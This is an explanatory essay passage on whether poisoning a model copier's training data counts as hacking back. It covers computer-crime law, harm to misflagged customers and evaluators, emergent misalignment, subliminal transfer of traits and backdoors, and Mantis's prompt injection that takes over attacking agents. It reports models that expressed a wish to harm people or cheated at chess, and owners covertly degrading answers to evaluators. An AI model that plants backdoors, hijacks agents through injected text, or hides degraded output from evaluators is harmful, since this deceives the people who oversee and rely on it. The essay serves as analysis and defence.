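Anthropic and OpenAI use these open measures to withhold reasoning or refuse requests. The measures are active defences, but not "attack as defence", because they don't put false information into an answer. A copier who gets past them gets genuine reasoning, and a customer they stop by mistake usually knows something went wrong.

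### Did the copiers move to OpenAI?

The Information alleged in October that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained new models on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* identifies the new models as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's upgraded V4.1-Flash 1017, and adds that neither laboratory, nor OpenAI, immediately responded to Reuters. According to IBTimes UK, sources said that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the laboratories towards OpenAI, whose API they considered less well protected.

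OpenAI's later test gives this account some indirect support. The original safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, the model the laboratories allegedly copied, let attackers recover earlier reasoning 54.0 percent of the time. This shows that Astra was an attractive target, but not who exploited the weakness.

The timing makes it less likely that copiers simply moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. The campaign whose core OpenAI linked to people associated with Moonshot began almost two months before Anthropic's rule for new accounts took effect. OpenAI also said its enforcement had increased significantly over the summer. Copiers were therefore using both companies' models before Anthropic tightened its defences, and may have shifted more of their traffic to OpenAI afterwards. Nobody has published traffic records from both companies that could show this.

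If copiers did move to other providers, Anthropic's figure overstates the benefit to the industry. Suppose copiers took 100 traces from Anthropic before the change and 10 afterwards, but collected another 60 from OpenAI. Anthropic would correctly report a 90 percent reduction, but the copiers' total would have fallen by only 30 percent. OpenAI shares signs of attack with other providers, and Anthropic has called for cooperation with cloud companies as well, since a copier needs only one poorly protected supplier.

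## When would a poisoned answer count as hacking back?

The defences that Anthropic and OpenAI adopted openly take effect on the companies' own servers, whereas a poisoned answer takes effect on someone else's computer, after the copier has trained a model on it. If the original model's owner designed the answer to do damage there, the copier could accuse the owner of hacking back.

Hacking back means that the victim of a cyberattack breaks into or damages the attacker's system without authority. A company might break into a thief's server to delete the stolen files, or flood the server with traffic to shut it down. Either would normally be a crime, even if nobody disputed who attacked first.

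### From decoys to damage

"Active defence" is a broader term in cybersecurity. George Washington University's Center for Cyber and Homeland Security, in *Into the Gray Zone* (2016), defines it as a range of measures between ordinary passive protection, such as firewalls, and offence. The report warns against using the term as another name for hacking back.

The mildest of these measures stay within the defender's own network. A honeypot is a decoy server that attracts intruders so that the defender can watch them, and a tarpit slows them down. Beacons, which are pieces of code hidden in a file, carry more risk. They alert the owner if someone removes the file, and some also send back details of the computers it passes through. "Dye pack" can be another name for a beacon, but some people use it for a version that damages its surroundings, like the exploding packs that banks hide among banknotes.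 The riskiest measures include encrypting stolen files on a third party's computer and entering the thief's network to recover them. The report says companies should use these only in close cooperation with a government, and advises against recovery missions even then.

Most defences against model theft have a rough equivalent in cybersecurity.

| Cybersecurity measure | Where it takes effect | Nearest equivalent for a copied model |
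|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Defender's network | Refusing a suspicious request |
| Tarpit | Defender's network | Proof of work |
| Decoy files | Defender's network | Planted facts that waste queries |
| Beacon | Thief's computer | Watermark |
| Destructive dye pack | Thief's computer | Harmful backdoor |
| Hacking back | Thief's computer | Entering a rival's system to set off the backdoor |

HoneypotNet is named after the honeypot, one of the mildest measures, but its backdoor works more like a destructive dye pack. Unlike a dye pack, though, a poisoned answer contains no code that runs on the thief's computer, and it does nothing until the copier trains a model on it.

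Cybersecurity policy specialists disagree about where hacking back begins. The report draws the line partly by intent, so it treats breaking in to recover stolen data differently from breaking in to cause harm. Nuala O'Connor, one of the project's four leaders, objected in an appendix that intent is hard to measure, especially for the person whose computer was broken into. She would draw the line at unauthorised access to another's computer. Attackers often work through innocent people's machines, and defenders make mistakes. She cites a Microsoft operation that targeted two networks of hijacked computers but also disrupted an internet-address service for 5 million people.

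A poisoned answer is probably not hacking back by O'Connor's test, because the owner never enters the copier's computer. But she counts dye packs as unauthorised access because they put harmful code on someone else's system, even though the thief carried the file there. If a court saw a backdoor the same way, the backdoor would count as hacking back by her test.

### Three computer-crime laws

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, includes an offence that doesn't require access to a computer. Under 18 U.S.C. 1030(a)(5)(A), a person commits this offence by knowingly causing the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damaging a "protected computer" without authorisation.

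*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) explains that damage includes any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. A protected computer can be almost any machine connected to the internet. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) notes that it can also be a computer abroad whose use affects American commerce. The computers of a Beijing laboratory that sells its model to American customers would probably qualify. Under the Act, prosecutors can bring charges and victims can sue, although a lawsuit usually requires at least $5,000 in losses or a more serious harm, such as an injury.

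Under section 3 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence if they do an act in relation to a computer, know that the act is unauthorised, and either intend it to impair a computer, a program or the reliability of data or are reckless about whether it will. The maximum sentence is ten years. Under section 17, an act is unauthorised if the person who does it isn't responsible for the computer and has no consent from anyone who is.

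Some details of section 3 fit poisoned answers closely. The offender doesn't need to have a particular computer in mind, so an owner couldn't avoid liability by saying they didn't know who was copying the model. Temporary impairment counts, so the owner might still be liable even if the copier could restore an earlier version of the copy. "Doing an act" also includes causing someone else to do it, so a prosecutor could argue that the owner caused the harmful training.

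The EU's Directive 2013/40 requires member states to criminalise two relevant kinds of interference. Article 4 covers seriously hindering or interrupting an information system, for example by entering or damaging data. Article 5 covers damaging, deteriorating or altering data on such a system. Both apply only to someone who acts intentionally and "without right", which usually means without the system owner's permission. States may exempt minor cases.

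The difference over recklessness could matter to an owner who wants only to mark copies but knows that the mark might make them less accurate. Under the US offence and the EU directive, that owner could say the damage wasn't intended. In Britain, lack of intent would not be a complete answer.

### The bill that would have helped victims

None of these laws has a general exception for someone defending against a theft. In October 2017, two members of the US House of Representatives, Tom Graves and Kyrsten Sinema, proposed one in the *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act*. It would have given people a defence to prosecution if they were responding to unauthorised intrusions into their computers. The bill died in committee, according to the legislation tracker LegiScan.

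Supporters introduced a new version, the *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2019), on 13 June 2019. It would have limited active defence to qualified defenders who were highly confident of their attacker's identity. It also urged them to take extreme care not to harm intermediary computers or break another country's law. It never received a House floor vote either.

The position has changed little since. In an opinion piece for The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, a former commander of the US Army's computer emergency team looks back on the prosecutions of 2025 and complains that a hospital watching its files leave the network can only record the theft and call the FBI. If the hospital interferes with the next computer in the chain, it commits a federal crime. The former commander rejects hacking back but wants Congress to consider a narrow right to interrupt a theft in progress.

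Neither the 2017 bill nor the newer proposal fits model extraction well. Both concern someone who breaks into a computer, but someone copying a model may use an ordinary account and receive only answers the owner chose to send. A poisoned answer also does its damage after the copier has collected it, so it wouldn't interrupt a theft in progress.

Other countries' laws could also apply. The law firm Covington & Burling, in an analysis printed with the Center for Cyber and Homeland Security report, notes that Germany has made hacking back illegal and that an American company could be liable under the law of the country where its countermeasure takes effect. An owner who poisons answers usually can't know which country that will be.

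### Who damaged the copy?

The owner can argue that the copier caused the damage. The copier chose the inputs, requested the answers, stored them and trained a model on them, probably in breach of the owner's terms. The owner sent only what the copier had asked for. The owner can also argue that someone who takes answers without permission is poorly placed to complain about their quality.

Calo and colleagues describe a court decision that gives this argument some support. A gambler discovered that pressing an electronic poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it declare him the winner. The federal court agreed that the machine was a protected computer, but refused to treat him as a hacker because he hadn't bypassed any security measure. An owner who writes misleading answers doesn't bypass the copier's security either. But the decision is unpublished, which gives it little weight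 as a precedent, and the gambler didn't damage the machine.

The copier can point out that people also download and run trojans, harmful programs disguised as useful ones, and that this doesn't excuse whoever wrote them. Siva Kumar and colleagues list trojans among the things that can violate section 1030(a)(5)(A). Victims run a trojan only because it looks useful, and a copier likewise trains on a poisoned answer only because it looks genuine.

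Courts have held that consent to receive messages has limits. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), where a teenager had sent a former employer millions of emails, the English High Court held that a company that accepts email doesn't consent to a flood of it sent to disrupt its system. An American appeals court took a similar view of damage in a case against a union that swamped a business with calls and emails. A copier could argue that asking for answers isn't consent to answers built to cause harm. But the copier asks for every answer, while the companies in those cases hadn't asked for the messages.

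The owner's terms of service have a limited effect on this argument. If the terms forbid training, the copier has broken a contract, but that doesn't give the owner permission to damage a computer. That permission has to come from the person responsible for the computer. The owner would have a better case if the terms said openly that it might return altered answers when it suspected extraction, because a copier who accepted those terms and trained anyway would find it harder to claim surprise. This wouldn't apply to someone who bought the transcripts from a reseller and never accepted the terms.

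### Five actions, from refusal to attack

Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues wrote in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) that judges had so far had little reason to apply existing law to attacks on machine learning. Since then, no court appears to have ruled on a model owner who poisoned a copier's training data. The estimates in the table are therefore predictions of how the offences would apply, and a court could disagree.

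| Action | US offence | UK offence | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to answer | No | No | No |
| Returning a degraded answer | Unlikely, but arguable if an existing model gets worse | Arguable | Unlikely, but arguable if an existing model gets worse |
| Planting an identifying mark | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Planting a harmful backdoor | Arguable | Arguable, more strongly in Scotland | Arguable |
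| Sending the trigger to a deployed copy | Depends on the method | Depends on the method | Depends on the method |

Refusing to answer is the easiest defence to distinguish from hacking back. It doesn't change the copier's computer, and a model left incomplete for lack of data isn't impaired in any ordinary sense. The same is true of rounding probabilities or hiding a reasoning trace, which only give the copier less information.

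A court would have to decide what to measure the damage from a degraded answer against. Suppose a copier trains a new model that solves 40 of 100 test problems, when unaltered answers would have produced one that solved 60. The copier has lost an improvement they hoped for, but the model was never better than it is now. Now suppose the copier already has a model that solves 60 problems, and training on poisoned answers reduces this to 50. An existing program has become worse, which looks much more like impairment. A student model got worse in this way in the tests of antidistillation sampling.

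Siva Kumar and colleagues asked in 2018 at what point a machine-learning system becomes "damaged", and suggested that the answer is less clear when a system has open-ended purposes or learns from its users. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court said that the Act's definition of damage focuses on technological harms such as corrupted files. A model that behaves as it was trained to but gives worse answers may not fit that description, which would favour owners. However, the case was about unauthorised access, so the Court didn't have to settle the meaning of damage.

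An identifying mark is safer for the owner because its purpose is to provide evidence. Mapmakers have long added false streets to their maps to catch rivals who copy them. This makes the rival's map very slightly worse, but the mapmaker's aim is to recognise the copy. DAWN's few planted errors are similar, and even if they counted as interference, European states could treat them as a minor case. A mark that noticeably reduces the copy's accuracy, as *Neural Honeytrace* does, is less safe because a British court could find that the owner knew the risk and ignored it.

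An owner who plants a harmful backdoor can no longer say that damage was a side effect, because the owner chose both the wrong behaviour and the trigger that sets it off. In their 2020 chart of legal risks, Siva Kumar and colleagues answer "Yes" to whether poisoning violates section 1030(a)(5)(A). The 2018 paper says only that poisoning a healthcare dataset could "plausibly" violate the Act. In its example, the attack changed the drug dosages of a tenth of the patients by 359 percent.

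Both papers discuss outsiders who put bad data into a system that someone else runs. In one of their examples, internet trolls taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to post racist messages. A model owner's poisoned answers, by contrast, reach the copier only when the copier requests them. Calo and colleagues imagine a case closer to this, in which a lender invites the public to rate behaviour as risky or cautious. Some teenagers upload thousands of skateboarding pictures and rate them all as cautious, and one of them then gets a loan. Calo's group think it reasonable to say either that the teenagers planted a trojan horse or that they followed the lender's badly designed rules.

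A backdoor may also do nothing for months, and it is unclear whether the copy is impaired before anyone uses the trigger. An American prosecutor could argue that a model with hidden behaviour has already lost its integrity. In Scotland, section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* also covers an act intended to enable a later impairment, which closely describes a dormant backdoor. Parliament repealed those words for the rest of the UK in 2008, so a prosecutor outside Scotland would have to show that the owner intended the impairment itself or was reckless about it.

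If the owner later tests the copy by sending the trigger through an ordinary customer account, the rival's service continues to work for everyone else. The 2020 chart says that tricking a model with an altered input doesn't violate section 1030(a)(5)(A), because the system itself remains intact. The 2018 paper said the Act might cover such tricks, and gave the example of an altered cheque that a bank's software reads as worth more. The two papers have the same lead author, and their disagreement on this point shows how little settled law there is.

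If the rival discovers the tests, it can withdraw permission. Calo's group describe a case in which Facebook told a company by letter to stop using the site in breach of its terms. The company continued, and a court found that it had broken the Act. An owner who kept sending triggers after a similar letter would take a much greater risk.

Spreading the trigger into other people's pictures is more dangerous. In another of Calo's examples, the founder of a driverless-car company defaces stop signs near a competitor's factory, and someone is hurt when the competitor's car fails to stop. Calo's group think a court might treat the altered sign as transmitted information that caused damage, although they consider this a stretch and see a good case against it. Publishing the trigger for others to use may not protect the owner, because in England encouraging someone to commit an offence is itself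 an offence.

Entering the rival's system to add the trigger to its stored photographs would be hacking back by any definition, because it involves unauthorised access. If the trigger disrupted the rival's service, the owner would also have caused damage there.

### Why the copier may have broken fewer laws

The 2020 chart is awkward for owners. It lists poisoning a model as a violation of section 1030(a)(5)(A), but not stealing one through its answers, because the original still works perfectly. Copying could violate the Act's separate rule against exceeding authorised access, but only if courts treated a breach of the terms of service as enough. Siva Kumar and colleagues correctly predicted that the Supreme Court would read that rule narrowly in *Van Buren*. A copier who opens new accounts under false names after being banned is in a weaker legal position than one who only ignores the terms.

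Copyright law may not help much either. Siva Kumar and colleagues explained in 2018 that copyright protects a program's code, not what the program does, and a substitute model is unlikely to share the original's code. Trade-secret law requires the owner to have taken reasonable precautions. A contract binds the people who use the API, but not someone who later obtains the copy from them. These gaps help explain why an owner might prefer to act alone.

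The practical risk to an owner is smaller than the wording of the offences suggests. The US government has sided with American companies against distillation, so a prosecutor would have little reason to charge one of them for spoiling a copy. A copier who sued would have to admit training on the answers and show how they harmed the model, which would give the owner strong evidence for a counterclaim. Covington's lawyers think companies might be able to use an old rule in American civil law that lets people interfere with another's property when this is reasonably necessary to protect their own. But they warn that such interference could still violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

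### Mantis and the attacker's own machine

Mantis, which Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese built (*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, 2024), is much easier to classify. It defends a computer against AI agents, which are language models that plan and carry out attacks using software tools. It sets up decoy services with obvious weaknesses. When an agent exploits one, the reply contains hidden text that the agent treats as instructions. Attackers use this technique, called prompt injection, more often than defenders do.

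Mantis can use the text to lead the agent into a long series of pointless steps, which wastes its operator's time and money, or to get the agent to give the defender control of the machine it runs on. Pasquini and colleagues call the first passive defence and the second active defence, which they describe as hacking back. They report success rates above 95 percent with language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They ran all their tests in isolated environments because of the legal and ethical problems.

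The attacker's agent carries out the harmful step itself, much as someone copying a model trains the copy on a poisoned answer. Pasquini and colleagues still call the result hacking back, and most lawyers would probably agree, because the defender ends up controlling someone else's computer. The owner of a copied model therefore can't rely only on the argument that the thief's machine carried out the harmful step.

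Mantis is also more selective. It sends the hidden text only after an agent has exploited a decoy, which is fairly good evidence of bad intent, whereas HoneypotNet sends every customer answers from the same altered model. But a poisoned answer is less intrusive than Mantis. Even one that plants a backdoor gives the owner no access to the copier's computer, and its effect stays within the copied model.

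### What the owner owes paying customers

Honest customers have more reason to sue than copiers do, because they have paid for the answers and have nothing to hide. Suppose a conservation charity buys labels for 100,000 wildlife photographs, and the model owner's detector mistakes 0.5 percent of them for a copier's queries. The charity then pays the normal price for 500 labels that the owner has deliberately made wrong.

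Whether a poisoned answer breaks the contract depends on what the model's owner promised. AI companies usually warn customers that answers may be wrong and exclude liability for errors. Those terms clearly cover the model's own mistakes, but a court may not accept that they also cover errors the company added on purpose. English law doesn't let a company exclude liability for its own fraud. A customer might have a claim for deceit if they could show that the owner knowingly passed off a false answer as the model's real output, and that relying on it caused them a loss.

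The customer would first have to discover that an answer was altered, which is hard when the change is hidden. But an owner who uses altered answers as a watermark has to keep a record of them to prove theft later, and in a lawsuit that record could show which customers received false answers.

Private consumers have rights that a contract can't remove. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, digital content must be of satisfactory quality and match its description, and EU law has similar rules. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which include leaving out facts that would matter to a reasonable customer. Calo and colleagues describe how the Commission has used this power against companies with poor security. The Commission would have a more straightforward deception case against a company that sold weakened answers as normal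 ones.

Calo's group also discuss a lawsuit against Time Warner Cable, an internet provider that interfered with its own customers' connections to limit file sharing. Customers complained that this degraded the service they had paid for. According to Calo, the court found that the transmission didn't have to be malicious to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and that the reduced service could count as damage. If other courts followed this reasoning, a defence that harmed customers could make the model's owner liable under the Act too. But the provider disrupted working connections, whereas a wrong label leaves the customer's computer running normally.

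A notice in the terms would reduce these risks, though perhaps not by much. A customer who had read Anthropic's disclosure about Claude Fable 5 still couldn't have known which answers the company had weakened. The Federal Trade Commission doesn't generally accept that fine print corrects a misleading impression. A notice on each altered answer, with a refund, would solve most of the problem, but it would also let a copier identify and discard those answers.

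## Who else is harmed by a poisoned answer?

When copiers are rare, even an accurate detector flags many honest customers as suspicious, so an owner who poisons only suspicious accounts still gives those customers poisoned answers.

### Half of the flagged accounts can be innocent

A hypothetical language-model service has one million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to distillers. Its detector catches 95 percent of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other accounts, which is the upper limit Anthropic claims for its own safeguards, according to The Straits Times. The detector therefore flags 950 distillers and 999 honest accounts. Because honest accounts outnumber distillers 999 to 1, even this low error rate means that 51 percent of the accounts that receive poisoned answers are innocent.

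With only 100 distillers, 91 percent of the flagged accounts would be innocent. With 25,000, roughly the number of fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba, 4 percent would be. An owner doesn't know how many distillers there are, and so can't tell what share of the flagged accounts are innocent.

The owner could wait to poison an account's answers until the detector has flagged it on two separate days. If the two results were independent, about 903 distillers and one honest account would be flagged both times. But a hospital that sends mostly medical requests looks unusual every day for the same reason. If half of the wrongly flagged accounts are flagged again, about 500 honest accounts would still receive poisoned answers.

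| Detector | Distillers flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detector, one flag | 950 | 999 | 51% |
| Two flags, independent errors | 903 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Two flags, half of the errors repeat | 903 | 500 | 36% |
| Liu and colleagues' detector | 1,000 | 2,997 | 75% |
| PRADA, adapted to text | 778 | 72,927 | 99% |

The last two rows use rates that Liu and colleagues measured on windows of 1,500 requests, and treat each account as one window. Their own detector's false-positive rate of 0.3 percent comes from about 2,100 normal windows, so it is based on only about six false alarms. The five other methods they adapted, not shown here, wrongly flagged 12.5 to 16.8 percent of normal windows.

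A second test helps most if it examines something new, such as payment records, because it is less likely to repeat the first test's mistake. But the distiller receives clean answers while the defender waits for the second test, and a distiller who abandons each account after a day may never face one.

Counting accounts also understates the number of people affected. One account may belong to a company whose software serves 100,000 patients or pupils. Even a correctly flagged account can carry requests from honest people. Moonshot, for example, allegedly relayed its customers' requests to Claude. If Anthropic had poisoned the answers, those customers might have received them before anyone trained a model on them.

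### Mistakes that nobody reports

When an owner blocks an honest customer, the customer can complain, and the owner can restore the account and improve the detector. A customer who receives a plausible wrong answer doesn't know there is anything to report, so the owner may keep believing the detector works well.

If the 999 innocent accounts each send 100 requests a day, they will receive about three million altered answers in a month. Customers may have put those answers into reports, databases and programs, and unblocking the account doesn't correct them. An owner who discovers the mistake would have to warn the customer to limit the damage, but the warning would reveal the defence.

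### People who use the copy

People who buy software containing a language model rarely know what the model was trained on. Publishing a model's weights makes its origin even harder to trace, because anyone can download, adapt, rename and redistribute it. The publisher can't recall those versions if a fault appears later. For example, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned (trained further) published models from DeepSeek and from Alibaba's Qwen family. They had no part in the distillation that Anthropic accuses both companies of. Nothing shows that those models contain poison, but if they did, researchers like these would inherit it.

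A copier who finds the damage in testing bears the loss of discarding the model, but any flaw the tests miss reaches the model's users.

Even a modest flaw in a copied model could harm patients. Suppose a clinic uses the model to decide which messages a doctor should read first. If a clean copy overlooks 5 in 100 urgent messages and a degraded one overlooks 15, a clinic that receives 1,000 urgent messages a year will delay 100 more patients with the degraded copy. In software, a copied model might write a login page that passes every test but lets an intruder read the customer records. The programmer and the website's visitors would depend on this code and have no reason to doubt it.

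An owner would probably have to poison a large share of the copier's data to cause general damage of this kind. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) tested models trained on different mixtures of right and wrong examples. In finance, health and law, performance rose sharply as the share of correct examples increased from 10 to 25 percent, then levelled off. A copier with mostly good data might therefore see little wrong in its model's average score, although the average can hide serious errors on a few subjects.

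### A backdoor that strangers can use

Wang and colleagues describe how a model's owner could use HoneypotNet's trigger patch against the copier, but the patch works for anyone who has it. *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly warns that adversaries could use backdoors that prove who owns a dataset to manipulate a model's predictions.

Suppose an online marketplace screens sellers' photographs with a published copy of the model, and the backdoor's target class is "kitchenware". A seller of illegal weapons who knows the trigger can paste it onto each picture exactly where it works, because the seller controls the file. The backdoor then harms the marketplace and its customers, although the owner built it to use against the copier.

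A stranger could learn the trigger from a leak, or from a court case in which the owner used it as evidence. If the copy's weights are published, a stranger could also run the owner's trigger search on them without the copy's maker ever knowing.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to look for a language model's backdoor trigger without running the model. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic calculated from the weights. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger phrase. The stranger would still have to guess the rest of the phrase. Someone who designs a backdoor to evade this method can reduce its success rate to zero, but only if they control the training, and an owner who supplies only answers does not.

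Another approach is to let the model write freely and hope its output reveals something about the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a backdoor about Harry Potter, and only 1 of 512 outputs was related to it. However, a stranger may not need the exact phrase to set off a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words also produced harmful responses from backdoored models.

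Copying can also change a backdoor. In *MOVE* (2022), a trigger pattern recovered from a watermarked model resembled the real one, but the pattern recovered from a stolen version no longer matched. The original trigger might therefore stop working for the owner. A stranger who searches the copy directly doesn't need the original trigger, so they could still use a backdoor that the owner no longer can.

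An owner who only wants proof of copying has less dangerous options. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2022) attributes the security risk to triggers that always produce a chosen answer, and proposes a watermark whose wrong answers are unpredictable. The method in *Domain Watermark* (2023) instead teaches a model to correctly classify certain difficult images that most models get wrong. Neither method would let the owner take control of a copy, and both would need testing against extraction because they were designed for datasets rather than for answers from an API.

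### When bad code makes a model malicious

Training on wrong answers can also change how a language model behaves on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes expressed a wish to harm people. A version trained on secure code did not. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend.

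How often it happened depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein report a rate of 20 percent on eight questions that Betley's group selected after seeing the results, but 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI. They also produced it with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, which is a bad sign for poisoning because an owner would choose subtle errors to keep the copier from noticing.

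Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. Those characters behave badly in other situations too. The group found an internal feature associated with toxic characters, and could make GPT-4o more or less misaligned by adjusting it.

They also varied the share of bad examples in a training set of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was wrong. The toxic feature became more active at only 5 percent, before the behavioural tests showed any change. A copier could exceed these levels if most of the answers come from accounts that the owner is poisoning, but might not if they are mixed with plenty of other data.

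Neither Betley's experiments nor OpenAI's tested a defence against theft. They trained models on deliberately bad advice or code, whereas antidistillation sampling produces strange reasoning that mostly leads to correct answers. A defence that gives suspected copiers convincing wrong answers about medicine or code would be the closest match to the experiments.

Later studies differ on how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models and found consistent misalignment in only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion weights. In one test, DeepSeek-V3.1 had to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed it. The version trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote that it would confront the person with a gun and shoot them. Misalignment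 appeared late in training, and in 71 percent of the affected cases, stopping earlier avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the new skill.

Bad advice seems to affect smaller models more than bad code does. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion weights, gave acceptable answers to the test questions more than 95 percent of the time before it was trained on wrong advice. Afterwards, more than 40 percent of its answers were misaligned.

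A copier might remove the misalignment without knowing it was there. In the OpenAI experiments, training on about 200 good examples suppressed it. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can leave misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. One remedy adds an instruction during training that explains why the bad answer is wanted. After this training, DeepSeek-V3.1 still gave misaligned answers 18.4 percent of the time when the same instruction appeared. The rate was 3.1 percent when the training examples included full reasoning traces, so the form of the stolen answers could matter as well as their content.

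An owner would struggle to predict these side effects. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a survey failed to foresee the original emergent misalignment result. It also found that models can learn to behave badly in only one subject, but that learning to behave badly in general is more stable and efficient.

### Traits that pass through clean data

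Removing every visibly bad answer may not be enough. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that one language model could pass a preference to another through apparently meaningless data, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained a student on the lists. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues note in *Beyond Owls* (2026) that this worked when both models came from the same base model, but not when GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model.

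That condition protects most thieves, because they can't start from the victim's private weights, but people further down the chain may be less protected. A laboratory that has trained one poisoned copy might use it to write training data for its next model, built from the same base. The trait could pass to that model even if a filter removed every bad answer from the data. Nobody has tested this route with a theft defence, but in the model chains studied in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly in later ones.

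Dubiński and colleagues showed that a backdoor can pass from teacher to student this way. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French. The student answered in French for 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. For names that were not in the teacher's training, the rate was 20.2 percent. In another test, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, up from 10.9 percent before training.

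In the main backdoor experiment, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens. Few companies now reveal these probabilities, but a laboratory training from its own model would have them. A version of the experiment that used only the written numbers needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is reliable. LoRA is a common form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a few weights. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it depended heavily on the model's standing instructions. With matching instructions, one student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers to questions about preferences. When they removed the instructions for the test, the figure fell to 12.9 percent, not far above the untrained model's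 8.9 percent.

An owner also can't reliably control which trait spreads, because a planted trait may change as it passes from model to model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that a student sometimes picked up a preference for a different colour more strongly than for the teacher's own.

Careful training can weaken the transfer. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, reduced the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55 to 6.45 percent. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that several earlier protections required the trainer to know which trait to look for, and its own method tries to discover the trait first. The user of a published copy may not know it was poisoned, and so would have little reason to try either method.

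### Measurements that no longer describe the model

Researchers who test language models are likely to look like copiers, because they send thousands of similar questions in a short time. Some of Liu and colleagues' attack queries were in the style of SQuAD, a standard reading test, and an evaluator could send almost the same prompts to measure how well a model reads.

Suppose a model answers 80 percent of test questions correctly, but the owner's defence alters the answers to 30 percent of an evaluator's questions and lowers accuracy on those to 50 percent. The evaluator will measure 71 percent. In a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone would rarely move the score by more than 2.5 points, so the result looks reliable. Asking more questions makes the wrong figure look more precise and may make the account look more suspicious. A rival model that scores 76 percent would appear better even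 though it is worse.

A hidden drop in quality is most dangerous when evaluators are looking for harmful abilities. If the defence weakens the answers testers get about cyberattacks, they may report that the model can't help an intruder much. An intruder with an ordinary-looking account would still get its full ability. Another laboratory using a different account might get a different result, and neither group would know whether the other had made a mistake.

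*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) uses the term "anti-distillation hacking" for a model that reaches the right answer through reasoning made deliberately hard to learn from. Such a model would get full marks on a mathematics test that checks only final answers, but a student who tried to follow its working might learn nothing.

Researchers also use models as measuring instruments. In a study of whether poisoned data makes models dangerous, Schreiber and Goldstein used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to score how misaligned other models' answers were. When they had a second model score 100 of the answers, the two agreed only moderately. If Anthropic had secretly weakened Haiku's answers, as it once planned to do with some of Claude Fable 5's, the extra errors could easily have passed for ordinary disagreement, and the study's findings could have been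 wrong as a result.

A model's owner could exempt evaluators from poisoned answers if they register in advance. Their scores would then measure the unaltered model, but not the service that a wrongly flagged customer receives. Independent testers who want to check whether ordinary accounts get unaltered answers can't register without invalidating the test, because their own accounts would then be exempt.

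## Is it right to return deliberately harmful answers?

People may sometimes stop a wrong by doing harm that would otherwise be wrong. A shopkeeper, for example, may grab a thief's arm but not a customer's. A model's owner who returns harmful answers to a copier claims a similar permission. The usual tests are whether the harm is necessary, is proportionate to the wrong, and falls on the wrongdoer rather than on bystanders. Armies face similar tests under the laws of war. *CERIAS Tech Report 2016-01* (2016), a paper on hacking back, notes that those laws bind only states but draws ethical lessons from them for private defenders.

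### What can a copier complain about?

The simplest argument for poisoning is that copiers are responsible for the harm it does them. They agree to terms that forbid training on the model's answers, then choose to train on them anyway, though nobody promised that the answers would be good for that purpose.

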